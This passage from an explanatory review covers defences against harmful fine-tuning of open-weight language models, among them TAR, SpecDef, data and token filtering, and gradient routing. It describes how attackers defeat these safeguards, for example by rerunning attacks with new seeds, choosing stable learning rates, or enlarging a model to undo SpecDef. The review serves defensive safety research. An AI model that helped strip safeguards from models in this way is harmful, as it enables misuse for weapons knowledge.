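| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

On these averages, TAR kept most of the knowledge from returning, but it also lowered accuracy on unrelated general knowledge questions by an average of 10.6 percentage points. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Before tampering, its conversation score was 6.3 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model.

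An average can also make a defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker needs only one success. If 20 of 26 attacks left accuracy at 28% and the other six raised it to 60%, the average would still be about 35%. Tamirisa and colleagues did report individual results, and acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against LoRA and against some learning rates not used in its training.

### Repeating the same attacks

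Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a biology model that TAR's developers had released. They used the original code to repeat three of the original attacks, each of which fine-tuned all the weights on the forget set for 1,000 steps. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds.

The TAR paper reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. Some of the new runs gave similar results, but for every attack the best of the five runs exceeded 60%. An attacker could therefore have broken the defence just by repeating an attack.

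TAR seems to have worked partly by making the start of training unstable. In two of the attacks that originally failed, the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps and the loss rose sharply. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model before it could relearn anything. When they chose training settings that avoided this spike, the loss fell smoothly and the model consistently regained most of its accuracy. This helps explain why TAR looked almost perfect at the lowest learning rate in the sweep of older methods but failed within 66 steps at a higher one.

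Much of the knowledge also seems to have stayed in the weights. Fine-tuning on the retain set, which contains biology text covering knowledge the model was supposed to keep, largely restored its accuracy on the hazardous questions. Some of that text might help answer WMDP questions, so this is weaker evidence than Deeb and Roger's experiments with unrelated facts. But an earlier version of the TAR model showed some of its knowledge without further training. It scored about 25% with the standard test format and more than 45% when the researchers asked the questions in Llama's usual chat format and read its full answers.

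A later version fixed the problem with the chat format but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions. It also did worse than the original model on a range of ordinary tasks and complied with some harmful requests that the original model refused. None of this had shown up in the original evaluation, which measured usefulness with a narrower set of tests.

The same researchers found similar problems with RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal signals on harmful text towards random noise. At two of the three learning rates from the original study, the most successful of five runs made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples also restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions.

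Qi and colleagues argue that developers should say exactly which attacks a defence covers, just as a safe might be rated to resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. They don't conclude that such defences are worthless. A defence that survives ordinary harmless fine-tuning would be useful even if it offered no protection against an attacker, but its developers would have to claim only that it survives harmless fine-tuning.

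### Larger comparisons

TamperBench, a benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, tests many training configurations and keeps the most harmful result that leaves the model useful, so its findings depend less on single lucky or unlucky runs. Its harmfulness scores run from 0 to 1.

Five of its 21 models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released. Of these defences, TAR reduced worst-case harmfulness the most, from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, the benchmark's general knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of this gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. A defence called CRL slightly lowered average harmfulness when the fine-tuning data was harmless, from 0.35 to 0.26, but did not change it under malicious attacks.

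The released models might have been poor examples of their methods, so Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences on three models. Four, including CRL, left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others badly damaged the Llama models' general knowledge and still didn't stop the attacks. The rebuilt TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

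Defences did better when the researchers limited an attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of its data harmful, which is closer to what an ordinary developer might do by accident. When tuned for this weaker attack, a defence called Booster reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Against the full attack, every version of the two defences the researchers tuned left harmfulness at 0.82 or higher.

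TamperBench's results don't directly contradict TAR's strongest original results, because TamperBench tests refusals and those results were for hazardous knowledge. But TAR also did badly in other settings. It added no resistance in Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers, and the TAR model that Che and colleagues tested could barely hold a conversation.

### Attackers can train for longer

A defence trained to resist 64 steps of fine-tuning might fail against 6,400. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out that the developer must decide what length of attack to prepare for before releasing the weights, while the attacker chooses the length afterwards. They reviewed 15 defences and found that each was designed for a limited attacker, such as one who makes a small weight change or trains briefly.

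They then applied six of the defences to four models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps, at each of three learning rates. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the increases were as small as 0.02, so this alone doesn't show that the defences failed. The comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 for harmfulness after fine-tuning, and the undefended one scored 0.528.

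The one clear exception was a defence called VAA, which kept the harmfulness of Zephyr-7B below 0.07 throughout. But the defended model was much less capable from the start, averaging 43% on four general tests compared with 66% for the undefended version. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once at each learning rate, so they may have underestimated what a persistent attacker could do to the defended model.

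Simulating longer attacks soon takes too much compute with TAR, because it runs a new simulated attack for each update. PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), needs less compute because it reuses each attack. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for many steps and records the total weight change δ. It then reuses δ for a number of updates, training the model to give safe answers both at its current weights θ and at θ + δ.

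In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, PATCHER did much better than TAR, though the size of the advantage depended on the attacker's data. After full fine-tuning on one harmful dataset, the PATCHER model complied with 18% of the requests in a standard test, compared with 56% for ordinary safety training and 91% for TAR. With a different harmful dataset, the figures were 71%, 76% and 97%. TAR therefore did worse than ordinary safety training with no special defence, although the version tested was rebuilt for a paper promoting a competing method.

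The paper also gives a theoretical reason to simulate long attacks. Let T_test be the number of steps in the real attack and T_train the number in the simulated one. Under some smoothness assumptions, the relative error in the gradient that the developer trains with is at most about

η · (M₋ · T_test + M₊ · G · (T_test − T_train))

where η is the learning rate, M₋ and M₊ limit the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, and G limits how large the harmful gradient is compared with the safe one. Longer practice shrinks the second term. The first term grows with the length of the real attack however long the developer practises, so even a perfectly matched simulation becomes less reliable for long attacks.

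*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that, in 2026, researchers also obtained harmful answers from defended open-weight models without any fine-tuning.

### Models that break when someone tampers with them

A developer could instead let harmful training succeed but make it ruin the model. SEAM, the method in *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), tries to do this by linking harmful and harmless training.

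Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. An attacker who takes a small step with learning rate η moves the weights by −ηg_h. This changes the loss on harmless examples by about

−η · (g_h · g_b)

In an ordinary model, g_h and g_b may be nearly at right angles, so a training step on harmful data hardly affects general ability. SEAM's self-destructive loss trains the model so that the two gradients point in opposite directions. Their dot product g_h · g_b is then negative, so the same step raises the loss on harmless examples. Suppose g_h has length 2, g_b has length 3, and the cosine between them is −0.5. A step with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the harmful loss by about 0.04 and raises the harmless loss by about 0.03.

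A short attack might succeed before this damage adds up. SEAM therefore raises the model's initial loss on harmful examples, so the attacker needs more steps and does more damage. The developer also trains the model to keep refusing harmful requests.

The main weakness of this approach is that the formula describes only one small step from the released weights. The gradients change as the weights move, and nothing forces them to keep opposing each other after release. The formula also assumes that the attacker trains only on harmful data. A model that is both capable and harmful may still exist near the released weights, and SEAM only makes one way of reaching it harder.

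Neither TamperBench nor Zloczower and colleagues tested SEAM, but they tested two related methods. One, CTRAP, trains a model to give useless answers after a simulated harmful step. When Zloczower and colleagues attacked Zephyr-7B with this defence at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52 while average accuracy on general tests fell from 57% to 50%. The model lost some ability but was far from destroyed. The other method, SDD, was among the four defences that barely changed average harmfulness in TamperBench.

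### What makes training slow?

Rosati and colleagues looked for a general theory of how long an attacker has to train. As in their formula for bowl-shaped losses, the time depends mainly on the largest curvature L and the distance d from the starting weights to a good solution. For less regular losses, ordinary gradient descent needs at most about (Ld/ε)² steps to reduce the slope to ε. Under this theory, a developer has three options.

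The developer could try to trap the attacker's training in a bad local minimum, a dip in the loss landscape where the model performs badly but every small step makes it worse. Such dips seem to be rare in large networks, and finding one is computationally intractable. Even if the developer found one, training methods that add random noise could escape it.

The second option is to increase the distance d, but Rosati and colleagues see little promise in it because large pretrained models already lie close to good solutions for many tasks. The remaining option is to raise the curvature L, which a developer can do without limit.

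The formulas only give an upper bound on the number of steps needed, so they don't prove on their own that high curvature makes training slow. A stronger argument is that the sharpest direction limits the learning rate for the whole model to about 2/L. If that limit is low enough, training stops making progress. Many language models fail to learn at learning rates below about 10⁻⁶, partly because rounding can erase tiny updates.

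### Raising the curvature without changing the outputs

The earlier two-weight network, which outputs w₁·w₂·x, shows how this works. With the weights (2, 3), it outputs 6x. Suppose someone wants to train it to output 5x instead, using half the squared error at x = 1 as the loss. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the weights to (1.97, 2.98) and the output to 5.87x.

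Suppose the developer rewrites the weights as (2,000, 0.003). The output is still 6x, but the largest curvature rises from about 14 to about 4 million. The same training step now changes the second weight by about 20, and the output becomes roughly −40,000x. Avoiding this requires a learning rate below about 0.0000005.

SpecDef, the method of Rosati and colleagues, applies this idea to large networks. A weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. In a few layers, SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a matrix by a factor α, then adds a compensating layer that divides by the same factor, so in exact arithmetic the model's outputs don't change. This takes little computing power. Changing ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, took less than 15 seconds.

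The signals entering the compensating layer are now thousands of times stronger, so any later change to that layer has a much larger effect. This is also a problem for AdamW, the training algorithm used in most of the experiments. AdamW adjusts for the size of the gradient, but it still changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, and the strong signals magnify even a small change.

Rosati and colleagues prove that the strength of a single matrix can set a minimum for the curvature of the whole network. The largest curvature is at least

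σ(A) · σ₁(B) · σ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂

Here σ₁(B) is the largest singular value of the chosen matrix, and σ(A) and σ(C) are strengths from the calculations around it. The cosines measure how well the patterns in A, B and C line up. If the patterns are at right angles, a cosine is zero and there is no guarantee, however large σ₁(B) is. The main experiments strengthened 25 patterns in each of five randomly chosen layers to make it more likely that some would line up.

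### How well SpecDef worked

The researchers first applied SpecDef to a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology knowledge, then fine-tuned it at five learning rates, with three runs at each. They counted a run as diverging once the model's perplexity doubled. With α at 2,500 or more, every run at every learning rate diverged, usually within about 20 steps. Without SpecDef, the model scored above 60% on WMDP's biology questions after 26 to 120 steps.

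Protecting refusals took a larger multiplier. When Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on harmful requests, some runs didn't diverge even with α at 10,000, but all of them did at one million. For gpt-oss-20b, fine-tuned with LoRA, 10,000 was enough to make every run diverge at all three learning rates tested.

Training algorithms that adjust to curvature easily defeated older defences but failed against this one. Even Muon, the most effective of them, diverged in every run once α reached 100,000.

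The model stayed about as useful as before. Even with α at one billion, its scores on four general tests changed by at most one percentage point, and its perplexity changed by only 0.02.

However, a multiplier that is too small can help the attacker. Stronger signals produce larger gradients, which speed up training if it stays stable. With Muon at its lowest learning rate, the unprotected model hadn't reached 60% on the biology questions after 765 steps. With α at 1,000, the average number of steps fell to 335, and the average final score rose from 29% to 53%. A developer would therefore have to test the multiplier on each model before release.

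Each run was stopped and scored as divergent once perplexity had doubled, so the results don't show whether any of these models would have recovered with more training.

The most serious practical problem is that SpecDef blocks all fine-tuning, whether the training data contains requests for help with a weapon or a company's support tickets. This would prevent developers from accidentally weakening a safeguard, because even harmless fine-tuning would fail before it could do so. But being able to adapt a model is one of the main reasons to use open weights, so many developers would choose a different model. Rosati and colleagues hope that future versions can make training unstable only for chosen kinds of data.

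### A very large weight change that does no harm

SpecDef also illustrates that the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effects. If the 25 strengthened patterns hold 1% of a matrix's squared length, and therefore a tenth of its length, multiplying them by 10,000 gives a relative weight change of about 1,000 in that matrix. By comparison, random noise with a relative change of 0.03 across a whole model can measurably harm it.

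The model tolerates the change because the added layer cancels it exactly. Together they form a symmetry, like scaling one layer up and another down by the same factor. SpecDef therefore leaves any hazardous knowledge in place and changes only how the model responds to further training.

This partly supports the optimistic reading of tolerance, since a developer can use the freedom to rewrite a model's weights to make tampering harder. But an attacker has the same freedom after release. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef isn't secure in its current form, because someone who recognizes the change can reverse it. They didn't try to disguise the change because a more general limit they had found would also apply to disguised versions.

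### How much does it cost to undo?

A theorem limits methods that slow training by raising curvature while leaving a model's outputs unchanged. It states that an attacker with enough knowledge can bring the inflated singular values back down by making the model larger, using resources that grow linearly with the model's size. Making the model about k times as large can reduce the largest singular value to its k-th root. For example, a value of one million falls to 1,000 if the model doubles in size and to 100 if it triples.

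This is a bad exchange for the developer. Squaring the multiplier, from 1,000 to one million, only requires the attacker to double k.

The researchers tested the theorem on Llama-3.1-8B with SpecDef applied to a single layer. Once they enlarged the model enough, it passed 60% on the biology questions after 30 to 130 steps, compared with 80 for the unprotected version. They also protected every layer of SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small chat model whose refusals normally disappear within ten steps of harmful fine-tuning. SpecDef increased this model from 360 million to 876 million weights. The table shows how much the researchers had to enlarge the 876-million-weight version before it trained quickly again.

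| Multiplier α | Increase in size needed to undo SpecDef |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 4 times |
| 1 million | about 6 times |
| 10 million | about 10 times |

The number of weights the attack needed rose faster than it would for a single layer, because moderately large values in many layers multiply together. Even so, making the multiplier 100 times as large increased that number by a factor of only 2.5. Reported memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, which still fits on many consumer graphics cards, and the reported time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

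The same ratios would be a bigger obstacle with a model of eight billion weights or more, because the enlarged model would need specialized hardware. That might deter a hobbyist, but Rosati and colleagues don't expect it to stop a state that wants help with weapons.

### What the theorem covers

The proof applies directly to simple feed-forward networks, in which signals pass through a chain of weight matrices and fixed nonlinear functions. It assumes that the input data has a limited size and that the nonlinear functions don't greatly magnify signals or bend too sharply. Under these conditions, the only way to raise the curvature without limit while preserving the outputs is to change the weight matrices, and the attacker can counteract those changes. Rosati and colleagues extend the result to common modern designs, including those used for language models, with some more technical assumptions.

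They also claim more broadly that the attack works against any open-weight safeguard that relies on making harmful training slow. This claim depends on their argument that a developer can't make effective use of bad local minima or distance. The argument is plausible but less certain than the theorem, because it rests partly on past failures and on theories about typical networks. TAR and SEAM also change what a model does, so the theorem about unchanged outputs doesn't directly cover them.

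The theorem gives an amount of effort that is enough for the attacker to succeed, so attacks that take less effort could exist. The researchers think such attacks are unlikely against a well-disguised defence, because simpler attempts to shrink the inflated values tend to make the model unstable. A developer could also combine high curvature with other obstacles, so that the attack takes more effort than the theorem implies.

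Restoring the original training speed gives the attacker no new information. A few dozen steps may be enough to recover knowledge that is still in the weights. If the model never had the knowledge, the attacker also has to find suitable data and teach the model the subject, and the theorem sets no limit on how much effort that can take.

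## Does knowledge stay out if it was never learned or was kept separate?

Knowledge that a model never learned stays out much longer than knowledge that a developer tried to remove later, because an attacker has to teach it to the model instead of bringing it back. The most direct way to keep knowledge out is to filter the training data. In fairly small models, training the knowledge into separate weights and then deleting those weights works about as well. Neither approach stops someone who has good data on the subject or can put the information in the prompt.

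### Absence and suppression

In Deeb and Roger's tests, fine-tuning an unlearned model on some facts often brought back unrelated ones. But a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays barely improved on the ones left out of its fine-tuning data.

A small weight change can be enough to add a fact, so a model that never learned the fact may have weights close to those of a model that knows it. But nothing in the first model indicates which change to make, so that information has to come from the fine-tuning data. This is why the image classifier that Siddiqui and colleagues retrained without certain pictures did not learn them when it was fine-tuned on other images.

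In real subjects, facts are connected, so a model that knows a lot of general biology can work out some of what a filter removed. A few well-chosen examples may help it work out more.

### Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest public test of filtering training data as a defence against tampering. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with text related to biological threats and some without it.

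The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms that another language model extracted from research papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier checks the remaining documents and rejects those it classifies as hazardous. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

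The "strong filter" model used only the first stage and discarded every document with two or more of the terms. In a test on labelled documents, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant ones, but 56% of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. The "weak filter" model used the classifier to keep some flagged documents in the last tenth of training, which contained more scientific text.

Discarding so much harmless text did little measurable damage. The weak-filter model scored 44.7% on MMLU, compared with 45.7% for the unfiltered model, but did slightly better on three other general tests. The strongest filtering lowered average general scores by less than one percentage point.

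The effect on hazardous knowledge is harder to measure because many WMDP questions can be answered from the answer choices alone. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. Three other language models all answered the same 31.8% of the biology questions correctly without seeing the question text, so O'Brien and colleagues also reported results without that 31.8%.

| Model | All biology questions | Guessable questions | Remaining questions |
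|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

On the remaining questions, filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. But the filtered models scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others, so part of the remaining margin may come from comparing the options rather than from knowing the subject.

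The researchers then fine-tuned the models on research papers about hazardous biology, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted this fine-tuning, and did so for more than ten times as long as models protected by the best existing methods applied after training.

A milder test is better evidence that the knowledge was absent. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breakers, one of those existing methods, but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. Such text can undo training that stops a model from answering, but it contains little of the missing knowledge.

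### Why a later attack needed only 126 steps

The learning-rate sweep by Rosati and colleagues seems to contradict this result, although the two attacks differed in almost every respect. At the highest learning rate, the same strong-filter model exceeded 60% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions after an average of 126 steps.

| | Original attack | Later attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Research papers | About 1,020 WMDP questions |
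| Batch size | 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens | 6 questions |
| Learning rate | 2×10⁻⁵ | 1×10⁻⁵ and 3×10⁻⁵ |
| Maximum length | 10,000 steps | 510 steps |
| Test questions | Guessable ones removed | 255 held-out questions from the whole set |
| Measure of success | Accuracy during training | Steps to reach 60% |

The batch size and number of steps can't explain why the later attack was faster, because both gave it less data. The model trained on about 756 questions in 126 steps. Even at 200 tokens per question, that is roughly 150,000 tokens, or one two-thousandth of the text in the original attack.

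The learning rate probably explains some of the difference. In the later test, the model had reached only 47.6% after 510 steps at a rate of 1×10⁻⁵. The original attack used a rate between that and the later test's higher rate, and an attacker who tried several rates might have done better. But the original attack also ran about 80 times as long, so its one-third lower rate seems unlikely to account for most of the gap.

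The type of data matters more. A model trained on benchmark questions can learn how the benchmark's right and wrong answers are worded, and some of those questions may also cover the same facts as the test questions. Research papers contain the facts but don't show how the answers are worded.

Suppose 31.8% of the 255 test questions were guessable, the same share as in the full set, and the fine-tuned model learned to answer all of those correctly. It would then need to score only 41% on the rest to reach 60% overall. Before any attack, the strong-filter model scored 34.7% on non-guessable questions and the unfiltered model scored 43.2%. Learning the benchmark's quirks could therefore account for most of the rise.

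Two other experiments by O'Brien and colleagues bear on this explanation. Training the weak-filter model on nearly 99,000 general multiple-choice questions raised its score on the harder-to-guess biology questions by only 2 percentage points, so practice with the format alone isn't enough. But training filtered models on deliberately false biology documents often raised their scores too. The researchers suspect the false documents helped the models exploit patterns in the tests, which suggests a higher score needn't mean more true knowledge.

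The 60% threshold is also a poor measure of recovery for this model, because the unfiltered version scored only 52.8%. A filtered model that passes 60% has done more than recover what the filter removed, so it must have learned something from the new data. A fairer comparison would give both models the same fine-tuning and then test them on questions that can't be answered by guessing.

The data and the choice of test questions probably explain most of the gap between the two results. The later result should still concern developers, because if the model did learn real biology from those 756 questions, then models learn much faster from compact questions and answers than from research papers. Filtering would then last far fewer than 10,000 steps against someone who has such questions and answers.

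### Filtering individual tokens

Filters that remove whole documents miss hazardous passages in otherwise harmless documents. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology.

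In the more thorough version of the method, a classifier marks medical tokens and a placeholder replaces them, so the model neither receives them as input nor learns to predict them. The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and compared them with unfiltered ones. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth as much computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

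Token filtering also preserved more biology knowledge for the same loss of medical knowledge. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. They were ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

When Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered models learned this better than the unfiltered one. Filtering could have made the models worse at refusing, since a model may need to recognize a dangerous subject in order to turn a request down.

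Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew, because filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size. But the filtered models still got better at predicting medical text. If the factor stayed at 7,000, a filtered model trained with 7,000 times the computing power of an ordinary model would predict medical text equally well. The factor was still rising at the largest size tested, so the computing power needed may be even greater.

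### Keeping the knowledge in separate weights

A developer who filters hazardous text out of the training data needs to find nearly all of it, and loses its legitimate uses as well. Another approach, called gradient routing, is to train on all the data and steer the hazardous knowledge into chosen weights that the developer can delete later. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) in *Beyond Data Filtering*.

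SGTM reserves a small part of every layer for the forget set, and treats each training example according to its label:

- **Forget set:** the whole network processes the example, but only the reserved weights change.
- **Retain set:** the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- **Unlabelled:** training proceeds normally and can change any weight.

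At the end of training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. For an open-weight model, this has to happen before release, because anyone could turn the published weights back on if the developer had only switched them off.

SGTM's main advantage over filtering is in handling hazardous text that nobody has labelled. Once the reserved weights begin to specialize in a subject, the network also relies mostly on them to process unlabelled text about it, so training on that text mostly changes those weights. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how strongly different texts would change each part of a trained network.

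The researchers also measured how much knowledge leaked outside the reserved weights. They trained a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the forget set, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7% of the unlabelled tokens. With filtering, the model would have learned Spanish from all of the text that the filter missed.

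Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. This is encouraging, but all of these models are tiny by current standards.

In a more realistic test, the researchers removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia. They compared SGTM with two filters, one that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They then fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model.

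| Method | Steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning after training) | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter for biology only | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. The SGTM model therefore needed about two-thirds as much biology text as the original dataset contained, while the RMU model needed about a tenth. We would expect this if SGTM had removed most of the knowledge and RMU had mainly suppressed it.

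However, some of SGTM's resistance may come from its model being slightly weaker. SGTM needed 5–6% more computing power to reach the same general performance. The researchers also compared it with filtered models that they had stopped training early, so that all the models were equally good at general text. In that comparison, SGTM's relearning looked like that of the model filtered for biology only. They measured only how well the models predicted text, because models this small can't give meaningful results on WMDP.

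### Larger models and developers' own reports

By July 2026, researchers had tested keeping knowledge separate in models with up to 5 billion weights. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. Text on a restricted subject always trains that subject's module and sometimes trains the shared weights too. A company can then keep one model and switch on the virology module, for example, only for trusted users.

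GRAM gave an 800-million-weight model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and their results stayed close as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Models with a module removed also resisted relearning about as well as filtered models did, and much better than models that unlearned the subject after training. But the relearning test used only about half a million tokens per subject, and Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery with substantially more data.

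*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends gradient routing to models with 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. It targets unwanted behaviours learned after pretraining, so it doesn't show that the method can isolate hazardous knowledge during pretraining in models of those sizes.

Some developers already filter their training data. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models from scratch (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). This cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to the random baseline, while preserving useful abilities. For example, if an unfiltered model scored 55% on a four-choice test, losing a third of its margin over guessing would bring it down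 to 45%. That is still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

OpenAI filtered harmful content from the pretraining data for its open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to company documentation quoted by Fortune (2025). O'Brien and colleagues note that none of the developers who had mentioned filtering by August 2025 gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much protection filtering adds.

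### What filtering can't prevent

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but every combination of defences failed when the model was fine-tuned and then given the abstract with the question. The researchers point out that a model with a search tool may add little if the user could have found the same information directly. It may add more if the user can find a paper but needs help to understand it.

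Filtering also seems to do little for refusals. The same researchers attacked models with 1.7 billion weights whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text from the training data. These models resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than unfiltered ones and were more vulnerable to prompts containing many examples of harmful answers. The researchers suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help. These tendencies need no special knowledge, so a model can learn them from almost any text.

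An attacker with good data can teach a filtered model the missing subject without much computing power. The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics cards. Data may cost more, since producing the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000. Someone seeking truly dangerous knowledge might also need experts to assemble the material, but this would be a much smaller obstacle for a group that already has them.

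More capable models may also infer some of what a filter removed. In one experiment by Roland and colleagues, a small model trained without any children's stories about deadlines still predicted them as well as the full model had after 65% of its training. Children's stories have a lot in common, whereas detailed findings about a particular virus are much harder to guess from general biology. But a model that reasons well could combine general knowledge with published results. We can't tell how much a far more capable model would work out from the public filtering experiments, which used models with at most 6.9 billion weights.
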